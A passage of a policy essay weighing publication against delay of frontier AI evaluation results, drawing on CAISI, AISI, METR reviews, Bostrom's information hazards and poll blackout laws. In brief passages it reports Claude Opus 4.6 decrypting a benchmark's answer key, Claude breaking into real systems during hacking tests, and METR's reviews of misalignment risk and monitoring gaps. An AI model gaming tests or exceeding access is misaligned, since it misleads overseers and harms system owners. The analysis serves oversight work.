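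On September 9, more than two dozen organizations made a similar case in a letter to the president, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They warned that secrecy could entrench the biggest companies at the expense of open-source developers, because the companies know the rules and the developers don't.

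The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more narrowly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, check the assessments. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The benchmarks could stay classified, so the plan would improve the testing without giving the public any scores.

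### Congress

Budd's nonbinding letter of June 30 asked the administration to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible", which leaves room for exceptions. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds sent another nonbinding letter urging the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

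The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, bears most directly on the secrecy. It would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors and a co-author of the June preemption draft, argues that oversight belongs where people can see and question it, not inside the national security apparatus. Civilian control may help, but it wouldn't be enough, since CAISI is part of a civilian department and stopped publishing anyway. To solve this problem, a bill would need to specify what the agency must publish and by when.

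### What Britain publishes

Britain's AISI, which has about eight times CAISI's budget, kept publishing after CAISI stopped. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated network called Zero Energy and published the models' names, the finding, the scores and an outline of the method, as it had for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. Americans could therefore read AISI's test results for American models while CAISI's stayed private.

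AISI is less open than this suggests. Its reports come out at unpredictable times, and outsiders can't tell how many results it has chosen not to publish. Its reports on unreleased models also depend on American companies being free to share those models with it. Conner lists as an open question whether the White House framework prevents them from sharing models with foreign governments.

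## Can publishing a result cause harm?

Publishing a result can cause harm, but a delay prevents that harm only if something changes in the meantime, such as a software maintainer shipping a patch or a developer adding a safeguard. Otherwise, the delay only postpones the harm.

People who want to delay results worry that publication might show attackers which model to misuse, help them reproduce what the testers did, speed up rival developers, spoil the test for later models, or frighten the public and the markets. These harms come from different parts of a result, so a good reason to withhold a transcript may not be a reason to withhold the headline finding.

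### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted information hazards into many types in *Information Hazards* (2011), and three of them apply directly to evaluation results.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, once people knew that a nuclear bomb was possible, a capable state had a good reason to try to build one. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information, which can already be public. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of options to search through, and a speech about the most frightening one shortens the search. The raw material of an evaluation is mostly a data hazard, the headline is an idea hazard or an attention hazard, and the method is somewhere in between.

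Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book by his account, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An evaluator who suddenly stops publishing on one topic runs a similar risk.

Bostrom's "Information Hazards" catalogs ways that information can cause harm. It doesn't estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of information, so calling a result an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

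### Showing attackers where to look

A criminal who wants to use AI has many models to choose from and many things to try, most of which won't work. A credible report that one model can break into company networks saves the criminal some trial and error, if they didn't already know this and can get access to the model.

There is some evidence that being told where to look can help. After Anthropic described several software flaws that Mythos Preview had found, the security company AISLE gave the relevant pieces of code to small, cheap models. All eight models spotted one of the flaws, according to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. They were much worse at recognizing safe code. When AISLE showed six models the repaired version three times each, only one was right every time. AISLE did not test whether any of the models could find the flaws unaided in a large codebase. A headline finding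 also gives far less guidance about where to look than a piece of code does, so this is better evidence for withholding raw material than for withholding the finding.

A few members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly didn't use it for cybersecurity, and Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). But the announcement revealed both that the model existed and that it was good at hacking, and either could have drawn them in.

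The best reply is that attackers can guess most of what a published result would tell them. The newest model from a leading company is usually among the best at hacking because it is among the best at programming, and companies advertise their models' programming ability. Skeptics also point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its launch caused no cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and that the version Anthropic gave to its partners was well ahead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was still two or three months ahead of the trend, so the lack of a catastrophe is mildly reassuring. But it was only one launch, and successful attacks don't always come to light.

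Most of the risk here comes from the headline result, and a delay reduces it if the developer uses the time to add safeguards or if defenders use it to fix their software. But they don't have long before open models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for most of 2025. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the big jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

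AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. It starts when the closed model comes out, whether or not anyone has published the results. Withholding a finding therefore can't make the gap longer, and defenders could lose part of it if they don't know about the finding.

### Helping attackers reproduce the capability

A published method is more useful to an attacker than a headline result, because much of what a model achieves in a test depends on elicitation (how testers prompt and equip it). Fort argues that the advantage in AI security comes mainly from the system around the model, such as the software that decides where to look and checks the answers. Fort's company, AISLE, builds such a system and so has a commercial interest in this claim. If the claim is even partly right, publishing a detailed description of the set-up gives attackers a good part of the capability.

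*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on a conference of more than 100 people, similarly distinguishes the method from the finding. It notes that a company or country may want to tell others, even competitors, that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, so that everyone can respond. But techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system, it says, could be too sensitive to share.

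The usual objection is that skilled people will work out the method themselves. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is the best-known test of that objection.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only its smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It worried that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce misleading text. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

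OpenAI used the delay to study GPT-2's risks. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of its writing out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more comfortable releasing the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone.

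The secrecy didn't last. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modeling also replicated it that month. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington were more cautious and adopted staged releases. OpenAI said in August that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model.

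When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could build such models without its help. The lack of misuse could mean that the worry was unfounded, that the precautions worked, or that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected the danger to grow as models became more reliable.

GPT-2 is also an imperfect precedent for evaluation results, because OpenAI was mainly delaying the release of a model. More relevantly, OpenAI also withheld code and training details, and other people still reproduced the work within about six months. This suggests that withholding a method delays others by months rather than years, at least when the method doesn't need rare equipment or enormous amounts of money.

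Whether a delay helps depends on the method. It can help with instructions for attacking a particular program, because a patch released in the meantime can make them nearly useless. But a general set-up for getting more out of a model will probably work on the next model too. It may even become more dangerous with time, since an attacker could combine it with an open model that has caught up with the one tested and has no effective safeguards. With a fixed delay of six months, the set-up could be published just as such a model becomes available.

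### How the Frontier Model Forum sorts biological details

AI companies have tried to write rules that address these worries for biology evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of an evaluation into three tiers by how widely an evaluator should share them.

Suppose a company tests whether a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Under Tier 1, the public would learn the test's purpose and limitations, and how the model and the human experts scored. It would also see one sample question, with the name of the virus removed if necessary.

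Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. They could see the full threat model, which describes who might attack and how. Details of elicitation also belong in this tier, although the Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted them public. As a compromise, it suggests publishing general facts about elicitation, such as how many hours testers spent on it.

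Tier 3 information goes only to the few people who can act on it. If the testers found a specific way to make the model reveal hazardous knowledge, they would tell the developer and perhaps a national security agency. They could share it more widely after a fix or after a set period (the Forum's example is 12 months). Tier 3 also covers private datasets and the data used to train a model for biology. The Forum's reasons for keeping training data private are partly commercial, which calls for some suspicion because the rule protects its own members' secrets.

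The Forum gives a timetable only for the vulnerabilities in Tiers 2 and 3, so most of the information in those tiers is withheld rather than delayed.

The tiers also depend on what the test finds. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the evaluator may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. If the evaluator claims that the model lacks an ability, some experts want more detail than usual. This makes sense for preventing misuse, because a description of how a model failed helps an attacker very little. But the public then gets the least detail about the most worrying models, and an unusually thin report would itself be a clue that the model is dangerous. OpenAI was more open about Astra, publishing a virology score far above its own warning threshold.

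### Speeding up competitors

Rival companies read evaluation reports too. If they learn that a competitor has pulled ahead, they might spend more or skip safety work, and a description of the method might save them some research.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the clearest formal version of this worry. In its model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others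 are doing.

Suppose there are two teams, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, which means each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The formulas give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public. It is highest when capabilities are public because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead, though a leader who can see a big gap doesn't need to.

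AI developers have at least a rough idea of their own capabilities, so the relevant comparison is between a 33% risk with private information and a 42% risk with public information. That ordering isn't very robust. When *e* and *μ* are both 0.5, it reverses, and the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

The model also assumes that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes this assumption and finds that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, public information helps on balance, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies this kind of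 model to states developing a dangerous military technology and also finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the first company to reach some threshold in the AI race will gain a permanent advantage. The original worry is serious if it will, but publication looks much safer if several companies will go on selling similar models.

### Christiano's argument for sharing

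Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that sharing information about language model capabilities is worthwhile even if it speeds up AI development somewhat. He had helped start ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, which was then deciding how much to publish. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) favors publishing test tasks, results and discussions of what AI agents do well and badly. It even favors publishing small improvements in agent design if they are hard to separate from the results.

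Christiano thinks the main danger is that people underestimate AI. Developers who underestimate it will spend too little on precautions, and governments will react too late. He guesses that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

He accepts that publication may attract investment and give researchers ideas, but he thinks slower progress later will offset some of the acceleration. If work on agents speeds up AI by a day now, he guesses that later progress will be slower by about half a day, because the easy improvements will already be gone. He also guesses that a day of safety research will be worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, so the half day regained would make up for the day lost. He expects the value of extra time for policy to more than double.

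He adds that people who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Overall, he estimates that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration, though he calls this a wild guess.

The half-day guess relied on agents being a neglected area with plenty of easy improvements left, which is no longer true. The point about insiders still seems right for released models, which competitors can test, but it is weaker for an unreleased model, whose abilities may be unknown outside the company. Christiano was also writing mainly about AI systems taking control from humans, not about criminals misusing them, so his estimate doesn't show that publishing a hacking method is safe.

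The competitive risk comes from the headline and the method, and it fades with time even if nobody fixes anything. News about who is ahead is usually out of date by the time rivals can try the model, so there is little reason to delay a result on competitive grounds after the model is released.

### Spoiling the test

If an evaluator publishes the questions, they can end up in the next model's training data. A high score may then mean only that the model was trained on the answers.

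Some models have clearly seen published programming tests during training. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems drawn from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had seen, and it stopped reporting scores on the test.

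A model can also search for a test's answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research test, and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions in one set-up and reran those problems with the leaks removed. The model still got 8 of them right, so its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

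In a dangerous capability evaluation, leaked answers would usually make a model look more dangerous than it is. False alarms are less serious than false reassurance, but developers who have seen several may start to dismiss high scores. A developer that knew the questions in advance could also, in principle, train a model to do badly on them.

Secret tests are also harder to correct because outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4%, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but after another audit it estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. In a hacking or biology test, a similar flaw could hide a danger. A few independent experts, shown the questions privately, would catch many of these errors.

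The risk comes from publishing the test questions and answers, which are part of the method and raw material. The headline and scores can be published on the first day. Holding back the questions and answers for six months doesn't help if the evaluator still uses them afterward, because they can leak into training data just as easily then. It makes sense to publish them when the evaluator retires the test.

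### Alarming the public and the markets

An alarming result might cause panic or lead investors to sell shares in companies that are in no real trouble. On April 9, 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an index of American software companies fell 3.1%, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). Cloudflare, Okta, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne fell between 4.7% and 7.7% that morning.

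The announcement probably caused part of the fall, but the index had already been falling all year, and one analyst mentioned worries about private credit. The fall also may not have been harmful, since a company's shares should be worth less if a new model threatens its business. CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* argues that investors overreacted by assuming that AI developers would take over the security industry. That assumption was a guess about business strategy, which no capability test had measured.

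A fuller report might have calmed some of the alarm by giving investors details that a headline about thousands of vulnerabilities left out. Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at *exploiting* software flaws, but that its advantage in *finding* them was much less clear. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

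Nearly all of this risk comes from the headline, and delaying publication does little to reduce it because the news will be just as surprising later. The news may also leak. On March 27, before Anthropic had announced anything, a leak about the model pushed CrowdStrike's shares down 6.0% and Zscaler's down 4.7% in premarket trading, Digital Today reported. An embargo also gives everyone who receives the result early a chance to trade on it.

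## What is lost when results come late?

Delaying a result also disadvantages the people who would have used it in the meantime. Critics of delay argue that prompt publication lets outsiders catch a developer's errors, gives defenders and policymakers more time to prepare, and lets customers and voters hold the developer to account. They also argue that it makes it harder for developers to publish only the flattering results, and that it removes the unfair head start of people with private access.

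There is fairly good evidence that delaying results makes errors harder to catch and selective reporting easier, but much weaker evidence that it reduces accountability. A serious objection to all three claims is that a developer can get most of the benefits of prompt publication by showing its results to governments and auditors in confidence.

### Catching errors

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), concludes that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim, which rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report. METR had also seen nonpublic material,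 so an ordinary reader might not have been able to reach the same conclusion.

Sometimes preparing material for an outside reader helps a developer find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff noticed only in August, while assembling material for METR. They found a fourth incident in those transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Because the transcripts were going to METR privately, this is evidence for outside review in general, and only indirectly for publication.

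The case for publishing results is that more people can check them, including people the developer didn't choose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do. Delay makes this worse because evaluators reuse their tests and new models come out every few months. An evaluator who learns of a flaw in a test half a year late may already have relied on that test for the next model.

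### What a report has to contain

Nobody can check a score published without details of the test behind it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what a model report should include about its chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still have run a bad test, but readers would have a decent chance of noticing.

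| Part of the report | What STREAM asks for | Why a reader needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | The threat in question, the scores that would rule the danger in or out, and a sample question with a response | Without a stated cut-off, the developer can decide what counts as alarming after seeing the score |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, quality control, and how the graders worked | A faulty answer key can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is |
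| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and how testers got the model's best performance | A model that refuses to answer can look like one that doesn't know |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | A few unlucky runs can hide an ability |
| Baseline | Who the human experts were and how they scored, or another comparison with reasons for it | "Better than humans" could mean better than undergraduates |
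| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, near-term predictions, time spent on interpretation before deployment, and notable disagreements | Readers can see whether anyone had time to think, and whether anyone objected |

Testing a model only a few times can miss a capability. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If 30% is its true success rate, a tester who ran only three attempts would see no successes about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and could truthfully report that the model had never completed the attack in their tests.

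Published reports often leave out basic details of this kind, according to McCaslin and colleagues. One of their examples is OpenAI's report on o3, for which OpenAI changed a public biology test from multiple choice to open-ended questions. That probably made it a better test, but outsiders can't interpret the score without a full account of the changes. Another is Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which describes a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning bioweapons. They warn that such a trial is worth less if third parties can't scrutinize the method. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) still counts both reports among the most detailed of spring 2025.

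OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra's virology test meets this standard fairly well because it includes the scoring rule, a human baseline and a warning threshold.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results across 635 benchmarks, which cover AI testing in general, not just dangerous capabilities. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the publisher left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different set-ups, rather than mistakes, could explain many of those gaps, but readers can't tell without knowing the settings.

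Some delay could help. McCaslin and colleagues point out that testers often work under intense time pressure to meet a commercial release date, which makes errors more likely. A few extra weeks to write up the method properly seems reasonable, but that isn't much of a reason to hold back the main finding too. A developer can publish the finding first and call it provisional, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

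### Time to prepare

Published results help outsiders forecast dangerous capabilities and prepare for them, for instance by building safeguards or defensive tools. Advance notice matters most for an open model, because the developer usually can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

For hacking, one can roughly estimate how much time defenders lose when results are delayed. If they have the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured before open models catch up, a developer that publishes its results three months after release uses up 43% to 75% of that time. The loss is smaller for a large security firm, which can test the model itself on the first day, but a hospital with two IT staff is more likely to rely on someone else's test.

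Reassuring results are also useful early. McCaslin and colleagues argue that good evidence helps governments avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. A legislator would want results like those from Active Site's trial of novices in the lab, which were mostly reassuring, before voting on limits for biology research. If a rule delayed only alarming results, readers would soon learn to treat silence as bad news.

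### Holding developers to account

A late report is useless for a decision that someone has already made. A business that signed a year's contract for Grok 4 on its release day could do little with the report that xAI published 42 days later.

Older industries have had much worse cases. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market, exposing many patients to serious cardiovascular risk. Merck deliberately hid the data rather than just publishing it slowly, so the case shows how bad the harm can get but not how likely it is.

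The claim about accountability also assumes that developers respond to worrying published findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, tested this. It examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. It classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

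The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings (86%).

The share of findings that companies neglected is probably lower than 86%, perhaps much lower, because a company counts as not having responded if it quietly retrains its model or announces a new safeguard without crediting the people who found the problem. Companies do sometimes act fast, as when Anthropic fixed a hole in its monitoring within a day of METR finding it. But customers and voters can only hold companies to account for what they can see, and companies have a poor record of responding publicly.

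Governments did little better. The Belfer Center researchers documented some policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Some of the findings were only a few months old, and policymaking is slow. Still, the low response rate weakens the claim that early publication gives policymakers valuable time, because they have rarely used that time in any visible way.

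The study didn't compare published findings with ones that evaluators delivered privately, so it can't show whether publication makes a response more likely. It does suggest that publication alone isn't enough. The researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and conclude that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up could make companies more consistent. If nobody has to respond to a finding, publishing it three months earlier may not change much.

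### Selective reporting

A developer that can delay its results can rerun a test and publish whichever result looks better. McCaslin and colleagues describe several related practices, such as reporting only the results of tests with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around the safeguards. On ordinary benchmarks, companies have tuned several variants of a model to a particular test and compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. In safety testing, developers would be tempted to make the model look weak rather than strong.

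Developers are well placed to do this because they run most of the tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal. Even when outsiders run the tests, the developer may write the version that most people read. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes one company that lets outside evaluators publish after a review and possible redactions, but also supplies its own summary of their key findings.

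Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a subtler case. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

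The public sentence was arguably true, but it would still have given readers the wrong impression about something that mattered for a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a possibility readers learned about in November.

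A publication deadline wouldn't have prevented that, because the problem was the wording, not the date. Deadlines limit how long a developer can keep looking for a better result, but they can't make it disclose a test that no outsider knows about. *Evaluation Cards* addresses this more directly by calling for the timeline of the results, who saw them at each stage, and which tests the evaluator ran but did not report. Reuel and colleagues based the framework on a review of 52 papers and refined it through interviews with 12 practitioners and policy staff.

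Suppose a developer finished a biology test in May, showed the score to its board in June and to a government in July, and published it in September. If the developer disclosed those four dates, a reader could distinguish a slow write-up from a result withheld until after a product launch. A list of recipients would show who saw the result before the public did. A list of unreported tests would help most, since an outsider who knows that the developer ran six biology tests and published four can at least ask about the other two.

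These answers would fit in a paragraph and would usually reveal very little to an attacker, so they seem worth requiring even where there are good reasons to withhold the scores. Getting anyone to provide them is harder. Reuel and colleagues' live tool omits some parts of the process, such as commitments made before a test begins, because evaluators rarely publish evidence of them. STREAM addresses the same problem by calling for developers to report what result would have changed their minds and whether they wrote this down in advance.

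### The head start for insiders

Until a result is public, the people who hold it may be able to profit from it. Anyone who knew about Mythos Preview before the announcement, for example, could have bet against software shares. Anthropic has now filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), so unpublished results about its models may soon matter to its own shareholders too.

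Insider-trading law covers some of this. It does nothing for a small company that is negotiating with a better-informed partner, or for a citizen arguing with a lobbyist who has read the private version. (Parties that commission private polls during a poll blackout have a similar advantage over voters.)

The worry that early access to results gives some people an advantage is plausible, though not well documented. Some head starts are good, such as those in coordinated disclosure, which give people time to fix a problem. The objection is to early access for people who have nothing to fix. Publication ends their advantage almost automatically, because everyone then has the result.

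### Is confidential sharing enough?

The strongest reply to the case for publication is that the right people can see the results without everyone seeing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes this argument. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of what it knows would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. It has therefore started giving a METR team roughly the access an employee has. METR will publish its risk assessments, so the public will get a judgment from people who have seen the evidence.

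Sharing results privately provides some of the benefits of publication. METR's work on the February and August reports shows that private readers can catch errors and object to a misleading summary. A government that gets a hacking result in confidence can warn power companies and hospitals. A private reader may even check results better than the public would, because a developer can show METR material that the developer would never publish.

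METR's October review of the August report shows both how much this can achieve and where it falls short. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

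The three reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence alone would have. A careful reader of the public evidence would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards. METR could correct this only because Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, let it do so. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

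Anthropic did use its redaction rights on METR's next big assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a legitimate worry for details of how to train a model, and Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in not helping its competitors.

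Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Confidential sharing works worst for evidence like this, because everyone else has to rely on the judgment of the few people with access. The public loses little by not seeing the paperwork when an auditor only has to confirm a fact, such as whether a company ran a test.

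In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes the fullest case for going further. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves and need only trust that the evaluators aren't lying. The argument is about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is young and there are no settled methods to audit against. It applies less well to evidence such as a working attack on a browser.

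Cotra gives three reasons why private access can't easily replace publication. First, companies learn about one another's safety practices mostly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details with a competitor. Labs have tried private exchanges and found them very difficult. Second, outside scientists have different incentives, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than a company's employees do from moving quickly. Third, publication lets others check the evaluators' work. If METR published only a verdict, nobody could tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and developers could hire the friendliest evaluator.

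That last problem is real. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that developers fund some of the outside organizations that help evaluate their models. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is sensible, but Anthropic both chooses the evaluators and applies the rule to them.

Governments avoid the funding problem but have others. CAISI kept testing after it stopped publishing, so American officials may know a good deal about the newest models that voters don't. Sharing results confidentially gives voters nothing to judge those officials by, and it lets more people act on the results before the public sees them.

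Developers and evaluators can narrow the gap without publishing everything. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the model report. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. Its November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

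## What do poll blackout laws forbid, and how have courts judged them?

Poll blackout laws forbid publishing opinion polls, but usually not conducting them. The bans generally last between a day and two weeks. Pollsters can still show their results to paying clients during that time, so a blackout works much like an embargo.

Courts have disagreed about whether poll blackouts violate the right to free speech. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a three-day ban in 1998, and the Philippine Supreme Court struck down bans of 15 and 7 days in 2001. But a UN committee accepted the conviction of a South Korean journalist who published polls a week before an election, and Canada's court later upheld a ban on reporting early election *results*. Hardly any of the judges doubted that a fair election is a good reason to limit speech, but they disagreed about how much proof of harm a government needs and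 whether a less restrictive rule would have been enough.

### How common the bans are

The most recent worldwide survey comes from WAPOR and ESOMAR (2023), the international associations for public opinion research and market research, which asked 200 experts about 157 countries. Of these countries, 46% limit the publication of polls before an election, 34% have election polls and no blackout, and 15% have no election polls.

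Most bans are short. In Europe, 65% of countries have one, and half of those bans last two or three days, according to ESOMAR's *The Freedom to Conduct and Publish Opinion Polls* (2022). In Latin America, the median is seven days. But Frankovic and Jodice (2024), in *Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World*, count 13 countries with bans of two weeks or more, including six where they last at least 30 days. In the previous survey, WAPOR's *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2017*, bans ranged from one day to 150.

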